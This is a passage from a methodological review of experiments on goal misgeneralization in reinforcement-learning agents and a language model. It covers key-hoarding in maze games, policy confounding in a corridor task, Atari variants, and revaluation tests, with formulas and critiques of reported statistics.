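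Barnett suggested interpreting the result by comparing the trained agent with two hand-coded ones, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, it had probably learned the wrong goal. He also wanted the test maze to be much larger than any in training. If an agent finds its way around such a maze and gathers many keys but opens few chests, getting lost clearly isn't the only reason.

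Commenters pointed out that hoarding keys would not show that the agent plans, because a very simple policy could do the same. One of them thought this hardly mattered for safety, because the danger is that an agent's abilities carry over to new situations while the intended goal does not, whether or not the agent searches through plans internally.

The policy could be as simple as going to the nearest key when the agent has none, and otherwise to the nearest key or chest. A third hand-coded agent that followed this policy would have no preference for keys and do no planning. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, if the nearest object is equally likely to be any of those remaining, it would collect about 8 keys on average before opening the last chest. An efficient chest opener needs only 3, so Barnett's comparison would class the nearest-object agent with the key collectors. Experimenters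 would therefore have to include such an agent among the hand-coded ones.

Another commenter predicted that the result would depend on how much of the maze the agent can see. An agent that sees everything can easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which works well with any ratio of keys to chests. An agent that sees only a five-by-five patch of cells has to explore, and in training it does well by picking up every key it finds.

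### What the trained agents did

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, described the experiment in an online post, and the paper by Langosco and colleagues appeared at a conference in 2022. They adapted Heist, a maze game from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games whose levels a program generates. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent trained for 200 million steps.

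In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The game displays the collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the displayed keys, leaving chests unopened.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They write that the agent "routinely" collected all the keys first, but give no rate. A rate would help because the nearest-object agent would also collect all the keys first in between a third and a half of such mazes, depending on how many objects they contain.

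The numerical evidence is a plot of average reward, which was much lower in the mazes with many keys. If the numbers of keys and chests were simply swapped, the agent could open equally many chests in both kinds of maze, so it must have left some unopened or opened them very late. Lateness is unlikely to explain the drop, because each step of delay in this training reduced a reward's value by only 0.1%, and halving it would take nearly 700 steps. However, if the test mazes had fewer chests than the training mazes had keys, even a perfect agent would have earned less.

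A commenter on the post, adamShimi, suggested that the agent instead collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. Such an agent would be slow but lose very little reward, so the low average reward is evidence against this if both kinds of maze offered the same maximum. The obvious check is whether the agent goes straight to the chests after it takes the last key. If it does, it was probably still pursuing the reward.

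Langosco and colleagues also turned the idea behind Barnett's comparison into a definition. For a path τ that the agent takes, they compute

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d).

The first sum gives the probability of the path if it comes from an agent pursuing some goal R, where η(R) is the prior probability of that goal. The second gives its probability if it comes from a "device" d, a fixed rule linking observations to moves. By this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation but its paths are, on average, more probable under the first sum than under the second.

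Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on gridworld paths generated by hand-written rules. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-pursuing agent, while mostly random paths had a probability of 0.07. The check did not involve keys or chests. Its devices were also very simple. They observed only the type of cell in front of them, unlike the nearest-object agent. A high score therefore means that the behaviour looks more like pursuing a goal than like a crude reflex. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimization of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described.

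### How many surplus-key mazes training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built a version with a sharper contrast. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent can open at most 3 chests in either, which removes the uncertainty about the maximum reward. Some mazes were impossible to complete, so the researchers also trained agents only on mazes of the test type to show what score was realistic.

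They then added mazes of the test type to training in different proportions. With ordinary training, agents kept giving too much priority to keys until these mazes made up about 10% of the training set. The agents hoarded keys even though they saw the complete maze grid, contrary to the commenter's prediction.

Other errors took fewer examples to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this error. Collecting surplus keys may be harder to unlearn because it reduces the agent's reward so little, but this can't be the whole explanation. In another of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, an agent that went to the usual corner missed the cheese and lost the entire reward, and correcting this also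 took about 10% of training levels.

The remedy from the previous section, a second program that searches for situations where the agent's regret is high, worked least reliably with keys and chests. The program has to estimate how much reward the agent is missing, and one method compares the agent's current score with its best score so far in the same maze. But an agent rarely opens all the chests by luck when there are only three, so the estimate of the best possible score was too low, and the program failed to select the mazes it should have. One version of the method did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the true maximum score, the same version prevented the error even when mazes of the test type were very rare.

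### Heist with the locks removed

In the original Heist game, the agent must collect up to three keys in a set order (blue, green, red) and open the matching locks to reach a gem. In 2026, researchers studying a small network trained on this game built a cross-shaped maze with no locks. Each arm held one of the three keys or the gem, so the agent could go directly to the gem. It went to the blue key first in about 93% of runs.

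The game also includes levels without keys or locks, where the agent walks to the gem, so training could teach the agent that it can reach the gem when nothing is in the way, and that locks need keys. But keys and locks always appeared together in training. This setup is very close to the previous section's proposal to withhold from training rooms with both an open door and a key. The researchers had a different purpose, but their result answers the same question for one network. A planner that applied what it could have learned would have gone to the gem, and so would an agent with the rule "fetch keys if there are locks".

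The preference for blue also counts against a general tendency to seek keys. An agent that sought keys regardless of colour would have taken whichever was most convenient, and that would have changed between runs because the researchers varied the positions within the arms. The agent behaved as if it were following the order that had always worked in training, so a fixed routine is the best of the four explanations introduced at the start.

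This evidence comes mainly from one saved version of one network, tested in a maze unlike most of its training mazes. The researchers also altered the network's internal activity to redirect the agent, as a later section describes.

### A language model that already knows the rule

The agents in keys and chests and in Heist had to learn from rewards what keys do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports key tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The prompt also included the rules for keys: the agent picks up a key by entering its cell, a key opens locked doors, and the agent needs to get the key first if a door blocks its path. The experiment therefore tests whether the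 model applies a rule it has just read, not whether it can discover one. The prompt at every step also showed whether the agent was carrying the key.

The researchers used three kinds of room and about 100 runs of each.

| Room | Reached the goal | Took the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |
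| The same two paths without the key | 75.5% | not applicable |

The model had no trouble using a key it needed, but in the room without a door it took the useless key in about one run in six. 97.2% of moves were optimal. According to a note under the results, 75% of the remaining moves went towards the key, so about 2% of all moves were mistakes in that direction. The text of the paper makes the attraction sound much stronger by stating that the agent leaves the optimal path and moves towards the key "in 75% of cases".

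Some mistakes will take the agent towards the key by chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually bring the agent closer to any given object, so the fair comparison for 75% may be about 50%, though walls and the position of the goal would change this figure. The paper doesn't give a chance rate.

The results with two paths don't show that the key made the model less successful. The researchers conclude that the key lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%, but these percentages fit 74 and 70 successes in 98 pairs of runs, a difference of only four. Even if both runs had the same outcome in all but four pairs, which is the most favourable assumption for their conclusion, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight.

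The choice of path is better evidence. If the model took the key's path in 66 of 98 runs, the 95% interval is about 58% to 77%, which is above half. But half is the right comparison only if the model takes each path equally often when there is no key, and it might tend to try one direction first. Reporting how often it took the same path without the key would have shown whether it does, as would moving the key to the other path in half of the runs.

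The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with goals from its training text, since collecting keys is common in games. An experimenter could test this without retraining the model by replacing the key with an unfamiliar object, such as a "grey tile", and telling the model that it opens doors. If the model then stopped taking useless detours, its associations with keys would be the likely cause of the detours. If it continued, the more likely cause would be that the model was told the object is useful, or that the object is the only one in an otherwise empty room.

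### Atari games with less to do

These experiments add useless keys to tempt the agent. Blüml and colleagues instead mostly removed difficulties from Atari games, for example by stopping the cars in *Freeway*. Their results show that trained agents commonly depend on features that merely accompanied success.

In *Pong*, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work found that agents learn to use the opponent's paddle as a guide. In one variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, but agents that rely on the opponent's paddle play worse. Maps showing which parts of the screen influence an agent's choices highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be tracking the ball.

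The researchers tested people and agents on one variation of each of 15 games. People's scores rose in 13 of the games. The other two variations were not clearly easier, since one added police cars that constantly chase the player and the other changed the layout of a maze. IMPALA, which handled the changes best among the agents that learn from raw images, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

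Some of the agents received information about objects and their positions instead of learning from the raw image. Changing colours had very little effect on these agents, but most changes to the gameplay caused large drops in performance. Misreading the image therefore can't explain all their failures. The same may be true of agents that hoard keys, although a network could still misread a screen with an unusual number of keys.

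In *Kangaroo*, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. Trained agents prioritize fighting the monkeys over the rescue, but training directly rewarded this, since the game awards points for punching monkeys. The behavior resembles hoarding keys in keys and chests, except that no agent there ever earned anything for a key. An experimenter who finds an agent seeking keys should therefore check the reward before concluding that the agent has pursued the wrong goal.

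### Wanting keys and misunderstanding them

An agent that hoards keys may value them for their own sake. It may instead have the right goal, valuing only the chests, but mistakenly expect that more keys will let it open more of them. Langosco and colleagues describe their agent in terms of what it pursues, but most of its behaviour fits either explanation. In its training mazes, every extra key made one more chest available. An agent that cared only about chests and had learned this relationship would also gather all the keys in the test mazes.

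The agent's attempts to reach the keys in the display suggest a misunderstanding. It already had those keys, so an agent whose goal was to own keys would gain nothing by chasing them. It may have treated the display as part of the maze, or the appearance of a key alone may have attracted it. Chests were plentiful during training, so the agent could spend its keys soon after finding them and probably rarely saw a display full of keys.

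A simple formula shows why a count of keys can't separate the two explanations. Let w be the value the agent places on having a key regardless of its use. Let q be how much the agent expects the key to raise its chance of getting the reward, and let R be the size of that reward. Fetching the key takes d extra steps, each of which costs c. An agent that weighs these considerations takes the key if

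w + qR > cd.

A key-seeker has a large w. A planner that wants only the reward has w = 0, and if its causal model is accurate, it has q = 1 when it needs the key and q = 0 when it doesn't. An agent that knows nothing about the key's role has the same q in both cases. If an agent takes a useless key, that shows only that w + qR was larger than cd, which could be because of w, q, or a tiny cd.

If both sides are close to zero, the agent's choice may be close to random, which fits the 51% of open-door rooms where Déletang and colleagues' agent A took the key. The formula also doesn't apply to an agent that fetches the key by a fixed routine, without weighing the costs against the reward. Changing either one wouldn't alter what that agent does until further training changed the routine.

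### Varying the length of the detour

None of these experiments systematically varied the length of the detour, although this would separate several of the explanations. An experimenter could build pairs of rooms that are identical except that the door is locked in one and open in the other. The detour d is the length of the shortest route to the goal via the key, minus the length of the shortest route without it (treating the door as passable in both cases). If the agent moves one cell at a time in four directions, d is always even, so suitable values would be 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The experimenter would test the agent in many rooms at each value and plot how often it takes the key, with one curve for needed keys and one for useless keys.

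Suppose the reward is 1 and each step subtracts 0.01. A needed key is worth a detour of up to 100 steps, so the curve for needed keys should stay near 100% over the whole range. If it falls, the agent has trouble finding or reaching distant keys, and we can't infer anything about its understanding from its failure to take distant useless keys. Psychologists use a related control when they make a trap harmless and check whether an animal still avoids it.

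How the rate of taking useless keys changes with the detour length d depends on why the agent takes them. An agent that neither values keys nor expects them to help should take about half of them at d = 0, if it picks at random among equally short routes and half of these pass the key. Its rate should fall quickly as the detour gets longer. An agent that values keys slightly, with w = 0.05, gains from a useless key whenever the detour is shorter than 5 steps, so it should usually take the key at d = 4 and leave it at d = 8.

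An agent with a slight false belief, q = 0.05, has the same limit. To tell the two agents apart, the experimenter can double the reward to 2. The agent that likes keys still values one at 0.05, so its limit stays at 5 steps. The agent with the false belief now values a key at 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, so its limit rises to 10 steps and it should start taking useless keys at d = 8.

The agent has to know that the reward has changed. A language model can learn this from its prompt, but a small network would need a visible sign that it had learned to interpret in training, such as a large gem in place of a small one. The penalty per step must also stay fixed. If the only penalty is that later rewards count for less, doubling the reward doubles the loss from waiting for it. The limit for the false belief would then stay the same, while the limit for the liking would fall by half.

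| Why the agent takes a useless key | As the detour gets longer | Additional test |
|---|---|---|
| The detour costs almost nothing | The rate falls quickly from its level at d = 0 | A higher cost per step makes it fall sooner |
| It likes keys | It stops at some length | A larger reward does not change that length |
| It wrongly expects the key to help | It stops at some length, possibly a very long one | A larger reward increases that length |
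| It has a fixed routine | It keeps taking the key | Changing the reward or the cost has no immediate effect |
| It associates keys with goals from pretraining | It stops at some length, or rarely stops | Calling the key something else reduces the rate |

An agent that is certain it always needs a key (q = 1) would accept a detour of up to 100 steps for a useless one, so over the tested range it looks the same as an agent with a fixed routine. Doubling the penalty per step to 0.02 would lower its limit to 50 steps, which is still beyond the tested range. A much higher penalty would reveal the difference, as would showing the agent that it can walk through an open door without a key, provided it can learn from this.

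The language model's results roughly suggest what such a curve might look like. The model took the useless key in 67.3% of runs when the key lay on one of two equally short paths, and in 17.0% when it lay in a room without a door. In the room without a door, the model made few mistakes, and most of them were moves towards the key. A weak attraction to the key would produce this pattern if a few extra steps were usually enough to overcome it. But the layouts also differed in other ways, and the room with two paths was much harder for the model to complete, so the two figures can't replace measurements at several distances in otherwise identical rooms.

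Even the full set of curves, like the open-door test, would not distinguish a planner from an agent with a good conditional rule, but a small change to the rooms would help. The experimenter could add a second gem worth 0.5 on the agent's side of the door, close to the start, and end the episode when the agent takes either gem. If the direct routes to the two gems are about equally long, fetching the key for the gem worth 1 is better only when the detour is shorter than 50 steps. In training, the detours at locked doors would be at most 20 steps, so the agent should always fetch the key, and it would learn the value of the nearby gem in rooms without a key. The test would then place a needed key 80 steps out of the way. An agent with the rule "fetch the key if the door is closed" would go for the key. A planner that correctly predicted how much the trip would reduce its reward would take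 the nearby gem, even though leaving a needed key behind had never earned it more in training.

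## Checking whether the agent keeps track of having the key

To use keys sensibly, an agent has to keep track of whether it has one. In training it can often succeed without doing so, because it can rely on something else that always goes together with having the key, such as its position in the room or the empty spot where the key used to lie. Experimenters can separate these cues from having the key by moving the agent, taking its key away or giving it one.

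### The corridor, cell by cell

The clearest example is Key2Door, the corridor from *Breaking Habits* introduced earlier. The key is in cell 0, the door is just past cell 6, and every training episode starts in cell 2. The agent observes its cell number and a signal X, which is 1 when it has the key and 0 when it doesn't. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and none for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 for each step.

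On the best route, the agent visits cells 1 and 2 twice, first without the key and then with it, so it needs X there to choose a direction. From cell 3 onwards it always has the key, so a network that ignores X there makes the same moves and earns the same reward as one that uses it.

The test starts the agent in cell 6 with the key still in cell 0. Fetching the key takes six moves and reaching the door takes another seven, so a perfect agent earns about 0.87. An agent that relies on its position goes right instead, and the episode ends at a locked door.

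The rule "go left without the key and right with it" works from every cell without using position, so relying on position isn't the simpler solution. If training still produces an agent that relies on position, the cause is probably what the agent experiences and how the updates use that experience, not any difficulty in representing the correct policy.

### Policy confounding

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, introduced the term policy confounding for this problem. An agent's own policy creates a correlation between things it observes, and the network comes to rely on it. In the maze with grass and sand floors, the experimenters built the misleading correlation into the training mazes, but in the corridor it comes from the agent's own behavior. An agent moving at random would sometimes be in cell 6 without the key, so position predicts possession almost perfectly only once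 the agent settles on one route.

The formal definition uses a state representation Φ, which is the part of the available information that the network actually uses. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward for action a in the states that the agent visits under its policy. On the right side, the experimenter sets the variables in Φ and considers every state that fits them, including states the agent never visits. Suppose Φ contains only the cell number. In cell 6, moving right earns 1 on the left side, because the agent always has the key there. On the right side it earns either 1 or 0, depending on whether the agent has the key.

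Suau and colleagues used a harder version of the corridor, without the signal X, so the agent had to work out from its past positions whether it had collected the key. It started training episodes in the first cell and test episodes in the second-to-last one. The researchers compared two training methods, PPO and DQN, with ten random starting networks each. PPO, which learns only from runs of its current policy, improved on the test at first, then got worse once the agent had committed to one route. DQN, which also learns from a store of older runs, performed optimally in both training and test.

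In a related maze, DQN's test performance fell when the store held only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, because nearly all the stored experiences then came from similar policies. Adding randomness was less reliable, since replacing 20% of a PPO agent's moves with random ones prevented the failure in the related maze but not in the corridor. With two possible moves, half of the random ones are correct, so an agent that has learned the route still makes the best move 90% of the time. *Breaking Habits* estimates that in its own version of the corridor, such an agent lacks the key in fewer than one in 1,000 visits to cell 6, so it is hardly ever in the situation that would correct its habit.

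### How the size of the updates matters

The simple training method described earlier multiplies each update by the return. An agent that moves right from cell 6 without the key gets a return of zero, so the failure doesn't change the network. Each success with the key makes the agent more likely to move right in cell 6. The agent learns to go left there only from runs in which it arrived without the key and turned back in time, and these runs become rare as the policy improves.

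*Breaking Habits* studies a common modification that replaces the return with the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s. V is the average expected return over all the states that the network treats as the same. The paper proves that the advantage also equals

(1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where P is the share of this state and action among all the cases that look the same to the network, and Q̃ is the average Q of the other cases. A very common case therefore gets a small update, and a rare one gets a larger update.

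The paper calculates these values for an agent in cell 6 whose network uses only the cell number. Here are its figures for moving right, under three policies that differ in how often they choose the best move.

| Chance of the best move | Visits to cell 6 without the key | Q without the key | Advantage without the key | Q with the key | Advantage with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 0 | −0.695 | 1 | 0.305 |
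| 70% | 1.8% | 0 | −0.960 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 0 | −0.994 | 1 | 0.006 |

For the first row, the average return is 0.831 with the key (1 for moving right and 0.662 for moving left, equally often) and 0.019 without it. Weighting these by how often each case occurs gives V = 0.832 × 0.831 + 0.168 × 0.019 = 0.695. Moving right without the key returns 0, so its advantage is −0.695. This failure previously didn't change the network, but now training on it strongly reduces the probability of that move.

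With unlimited data, the two kinds of update would average out to the same thing. They differ in practice because the network learns from small batches, which may contain no visits without the key. A large correction has no effect if no such visits occur, so the benefit in the last row comes mainly from the tiny update for the common case, which leaves earlier learning about the key mostly intact.

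In the experiments, agents trained on advantages did well from both the usual start and the test start, while agents trained on raw Q-values did well only from the usual one. This held for PPO and a simpler method in the corridor and two other small worlds, with results averaged over ten networks each. Most PPO programs also rescale the advantages within each batch, and agents trained that way failed the corridor test again. The paper suggests this rescaling explains why PPO failed in 2023. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in the corridor but made little difference in one of the other worlds. All three worlds were designed to bring out the problem, and the paper draws no conclusions about more complicated ones.

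A further check doesn't need the agent to move at all. The experimenter gives the network the same cell number twice, once with X = 1 and once with X = 0, and compares the resulting action probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_a π(a | X = 1) · ln[π(a | X = 1) ÷ π(a | X = 0)].

This measure is zero if the network ignores the signal. If the agent goes right 99% of the time with the key and 1% of the time without it, the value is about 4.5. Measuring it in each cell shows where in the corridor the signal stops affecting the agent's actions. The agents trained on advantages relied on the signal more than those trained on Q-values.

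These results make a failed corridor test hard to interpret. Two agents can train in the same corridor, perform equally well in training, and still differ in the test because a program scaled their updates differently. Passing isn't strong evidence of planning either, since an agent can pass by following the rule "go left without the key and right with it."

### Following the wall instead of remembering

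Déletang and colleagues tested a similar substitution in a T-shaped maze with a wide corridor. A tile at the start shows which end has the reward: grass means left and sand means right. The agent can see only the tiles next to it, so the cue soon goes out of view. One agent had a recurrent layer that could carry the information forward, and the other had no internal memory.

Without interference, both agents reached the correct end in at least 97.7% of runs. Both also walked along the wall on the reward's side in at least 98.4% of runs, so their routes didn't distinguish them. The experimenters then let each agent take three steps and pushed it to the opposite wall.

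| Cue and push | Correct end, with memory | Correct end, without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Sand, no push | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Grass, pushed to the right wall | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| Sand, pushed to the left wall | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The agent without memory had used the wall as a record of the cue, so after the push it went to the wrong end. Its failure also served as a control, because this agent could have used anything visible after the push that revealed the correct end. The other agent must therefore have carried the information internally.

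However, the push doesn't show what that agent remembered. It could have remembered the grass, or just that it had turned left at the start. Similarly, an agent may remember visiting the key's cell without keeping track of whether it still has the key.

The 10.7% is higher than expected. In ordinary runs with a sand cue, the agent without memory walked along the right wall and ended up on the left only 2.3% of the time. If being pushed to the right wall looked the same to it as walking there, the figure after the push should have been similar. Perhaps the push sometimes put the agent in a spot that its usual route missed. Even a small displacement can make the agent's situation unfamiliar, in addition to making the change the experimenter intended.

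Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) found in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* that agents use such traces without being rewarded for it. Their agents looked for a goal in a 13-by-13 grid, sometimes with the shortest path marked on the floor. In control grids without the path, the simplest agents needed at least 256 trainable weights per action to reach the goal. With the path visible, agents with 16 weights earned more than control agents with 64. In another experiment, the agent's own fading trail also helped. "Memory" in this paper means the number of weights, and the agents responded only to what they currently saw. The results therefore concern how much a network has to learn, not whether it can recall earlier events. They still make it likely that trained agents will use any convenient trace in a key room.

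One such trace is the key's absence from the floor. If there is only one key, it is missing from the floor exactly when the agent is holding it.

### Moving the agent and moving the key

Five changes to the room help distinguish these substitutes from actually keeping track of having the key. In the last two rows of the table, the agent starts from its usual place. There, even an agent that later relies on its position has to check whether it has the key.

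| Change | Relies on position | Relies on the key being gone from the floor | Fixed routine | Keeps track of having the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at the door without the key | Tries the door | Fetches the key | Fetches the key | Fetches the key |
| Loses the key midway, and it reappears in its old place | Tries the door | Goes back | Tries the door | Goes back |
| Loses the key midway, and it leaves the room | Tries the door | Tries the door | Tries the door | Looks for a key or gives up |
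| Starts with a key, and there is none on the floor | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Looks for a key first | Goes to the door |
| Starts with a key, and there is another on the floor | Goes to the door | Fetches the other key | Fetches the other key | Goes to the door |

If an agent that starts at the door goes back for the key, it isn't relying on position, but it may be following a fixed routine that always begins by fetching the key. Taking the key away midway rules out such a routine if the agent turns back, because a fixed routine would continue to the door. If the key reappears on the floor, an agent can still pass the test by noticing it there. If the key is removed from the room, no agent can reach the reward, so the experimenter has to record where the agent goes instead of whether it succeeds.

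Giving the agent a key at the start tests for the opposite error, fetching a key when it already has one. Placing a second key on the floor makes this test stricter. It also exposes a key-seeker, which would pass the first two tests just by going after keys whether or not it needs them. But an agent that takes the second key may just have come across it on the way, as in the tests with useless keys.

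An agent that passes all five tests keeps track of having the key, at least in these rooms. It may still be following a conditional rule such as "if the door is closed and I have no key, fetch one".

Where training episodes start helps determine whether a test is new to the agent. In the key room of Déletang and colleagues, the agent and the key started in random places, so some training episodes probably began with the agent near the door without the key, and a test that starts this way would show very little. Losing the key midway through an episode would be new, because nothing in training took a key away.

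The agent also has to be able to notice the loss. The 2023 corridor has no signal for the key, so silently removing the key would leave the agent with no evidence of the loss. The agent could then walk up to the locked door even if it understood what keys do, just as a person might after their key slipped through a hole in their pocket.

### Unfamiliar situations as an excuse

An agent can fail these tests simply because it has never been in such a situation. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained simulated robots to walk, then had each one take over partway through another agent's successful run. Humanoid agents trained with PPO failed from 3.9% of the states in their own successful runs, but from 81.6% of the states in other PPO agents' successful runs. The task and the physics were the same, and the robots had no key to keep track of. For a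 four-legged robot, which is easier to keep upright, the figures were 1.0% and 3.5%.

Even making a task easier can cause such a failure. *Amidar* is a game where the player fills in line segments while avoiding enemies. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) filled in one segment before the game began. This left the agent with less to do, but its score fell by a factor of about ten.

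The objection is weaker for the corridor in *Breaking Habits*. The agent has been in every cell, and under a random policy it lacks the key on about one in six visits to cell 6, so it probably met the test situation early in training. It must also read X correctly in cells 1 and 2 to complete the task, so its failure in cell 6 can't come from an inability to perceive the signal. Memory isn't the problem either, because X is always visible. Both explanations are harder to rule out in the 2023 version, which requires memory.

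An experimenter could remove the unfamiliarity by training from more starting states. Lan and colleagues restarted some training episodes from states in the agent's own earlier runs, which cut failures by more than a factor of three in most settings for the training method they modified. *Explore-Go* argues more generally that a policy is less likely to depend on correlations that hold only in training if it learns to act well in more of the reachable states. Training from more states is a good way to build a reliable agent, but it would spoil the key test, just as training with open doors spoils the open-door test.

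To check whether the unusual start is to blame, the experimenter can run a control trial in which the agent starts at the door with the key in hand. If it opens the door, starting there isn't enough to confuse it. If the agent has internal memory, a fresh start also wipes that memory, so it is better to let the agent walk its usual route and remove the key just before it reaches the door. A comparison run would interrupt the agent at the same point and give the key straight back.

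To check perception, the experimenter can vary only whether the agent has the key, in a familiar place where its next move should depend on having it. To check memory, the experimenter can show the agent at every step whether it has the key, using a signal it learned to read in training. If this makes the agent go back for a missing key, its earlier failure was probably due to memory.

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical version of this approach in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. In their example, an agent fails to find a hidden reward. It may not expect hidden objects to go on existing, may forget where the reward was, or may be unable to get there. If the agent succeeds on separate memory and navigation tasks, the first explanation becomes more likely. In one of their models, the chance of success is roughly the product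 of how well the agent sees and how well it navigates, because neither ability can make up for the other.

The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for the key test. Suppose that in control trials an agent notices whether it has the key 95% of the time, remembers where the key is 90% of the time, and finds its way from the door to the key 90% of the time. If these abilities are independent and work equally well in the test, the agent should fetch a missing key in about 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 77% of runs. Lapses in these abilities could therefore explain most of the failures if it fetches the key in 70% of runs, but not if it does so in only 10%.

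Baselines help interpret intermediate scores. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), which describes a simulated world for testing both artificial agents and theories about animals, provides agents that act at random and agents that follow hand-written rules. In the corridor, an agent moving at random from cell 6 with unlimited time would reach the key before the door in one run out of seven, so a score of 15% would be no better than chance. A hand-written agent with the rule "left without the key, right with it" would score 100%. Witty and colleagues add a third kind of baseline by training other agents directly on the test condition, which shows what score the training method can achieve there.

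Many agents also estimate their future reward, which can help locate the failure. Witty and colleagues compare this estimate with the reward the agent actually earns. In the humanoid experiments, Lan and colleagues found that one group of agents' estimates averaged 590 for states from their own runs. For states from runs of other agents trained the same way, their estimates averaged 305 where they went on to succeed and 103 where they went on to fail. Their networks therefore contained some information about the danger even when the agents could not avoid it. If an agent at the door without a key estimates a reward near 1, its estimate does not account for the missing key. If the estimate is low and the agent tries the door anyway, its network may contain information about the missing key that does not change its choice of action.

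## Changing what the key does after training

The swap of the red and blue keys, described earlier, is a revaluation test. The experimenter changes one fact about the task after training, shows the agent only that fact, and checks whether its earlier choices change immediately. This can distinguish planning from stored habits, but the result depends on which fact changes and how the agent learns about it.

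### Latent learning and outcome devaluation

Psychologists used this method on animals long before anyone applied it to computer programs. Around 1930 the American psychologist Edward Tolman studied latent learning in rats by letting them explore a maze with no food in it and adding food only later. The rats then quickly took good routes to the food, so they must have learned the layout of the maze without being rewarded.

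Outcome devaluation makes an existing reward less attractive. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then spoils the food for it, for example by making the animal ill after eating. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports that after short training, mice pressed less for a spoiled reward than for an unspoiled one. After extended training, they kept pressing regardless of the reward's value, even though they had learned that the spoiled reward was bad and licked less of it.

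People usually do better. In a devaluation experiment reported in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, participants responded for a devalued outcome in 10.17% of trials, but they also made errors in 6.79% of trials where the outcome had kept its value. Habit therefore explains perhaps three or four percentage points of the first figure. Individual rates of responding for the devalued outcome ranged from 0% to 63.64%.

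In another devaluation experiment, from *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, participants collected two kinds of coin, one of which then lost its value. They made their next ten choices without feedback, so any change in those choices had to come from what they already knew.

### A door that no longer needs a key

A small room can illustrate a revaluation test with numbers. The key is three steps from the agent's start in one direction, and the cell in front of the door is two steps away in the other. Two more steps lead through the doorway to a reward of 1. Each step needed to reach a reward multiplies its value by 0.9. At the start, the agent picks one of two routes and follows it to the end. If it reaches a locked door without the key, the attempt ends.

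Fetching the key first takes 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 steps, so this route is worth 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. Going straight to the door takes 4 steps in all and is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656 if the door is unlocked, or 0 if it is locked. The door is always locked in training, so the agent learns to fetch the key.

The experimenter then disables the lock without changing how the door looks, and puts the agent in front of it without the key. The agent steps into the doorway, and the experimenter ends the demonstration before the agent reaches the reward. The agent returns to its usual starting place, and its next choice depends on what it stored during training.

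One kind of learner stores action values, which are estimates of how much reward follows from each choice. Researchers call it model-free because it has no model of where its actions lead. After each step from a place s to the next place s′, it updates

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + 0.9 V(s′) − V(s)],

where r is the reward for that step and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 1 and the agent stores one value for the doorway, whether or not it has the key. That value is 0.9, because the reward is one step away. The demonstration therefore raises the value of walking into the door from 0 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It does not change any value stored for the starting place, where fetching the key is still worth 0.349 and going straight 0.

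This agent fetches the key. To correct its mistake, it would have to walk from the start towards the door twice. The first walk would raise the value of the cell between the start and the door to 0.729, and the second would raise the value of heading straight for the door to 0.656. An agent that always picks the higher value never makes these walks.

Another kind of learner has a successor representation, which stores predictions of the places it will visit. For each place s, it stores

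M(s, s′) = E[Σ_t 0.9^t · 1(s_t = s′)],

the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits counting for less. It separately stores the reward w(s′) that it expects at each place, and combines the two:

V(s) = Σ_s′ M(s, s′) · w(s′).

In the key room, this agent keeps a separate set of predictions for each route. After training, its prediction of visits to the reward is 0.349 for the key route and 0 for the straight route. The demonstration changes only the predictions for the cell in front of the door, where the prediction of visits to the reward is now 0.81. The predictions from the starting position do not change, so this agent also fetches the key.

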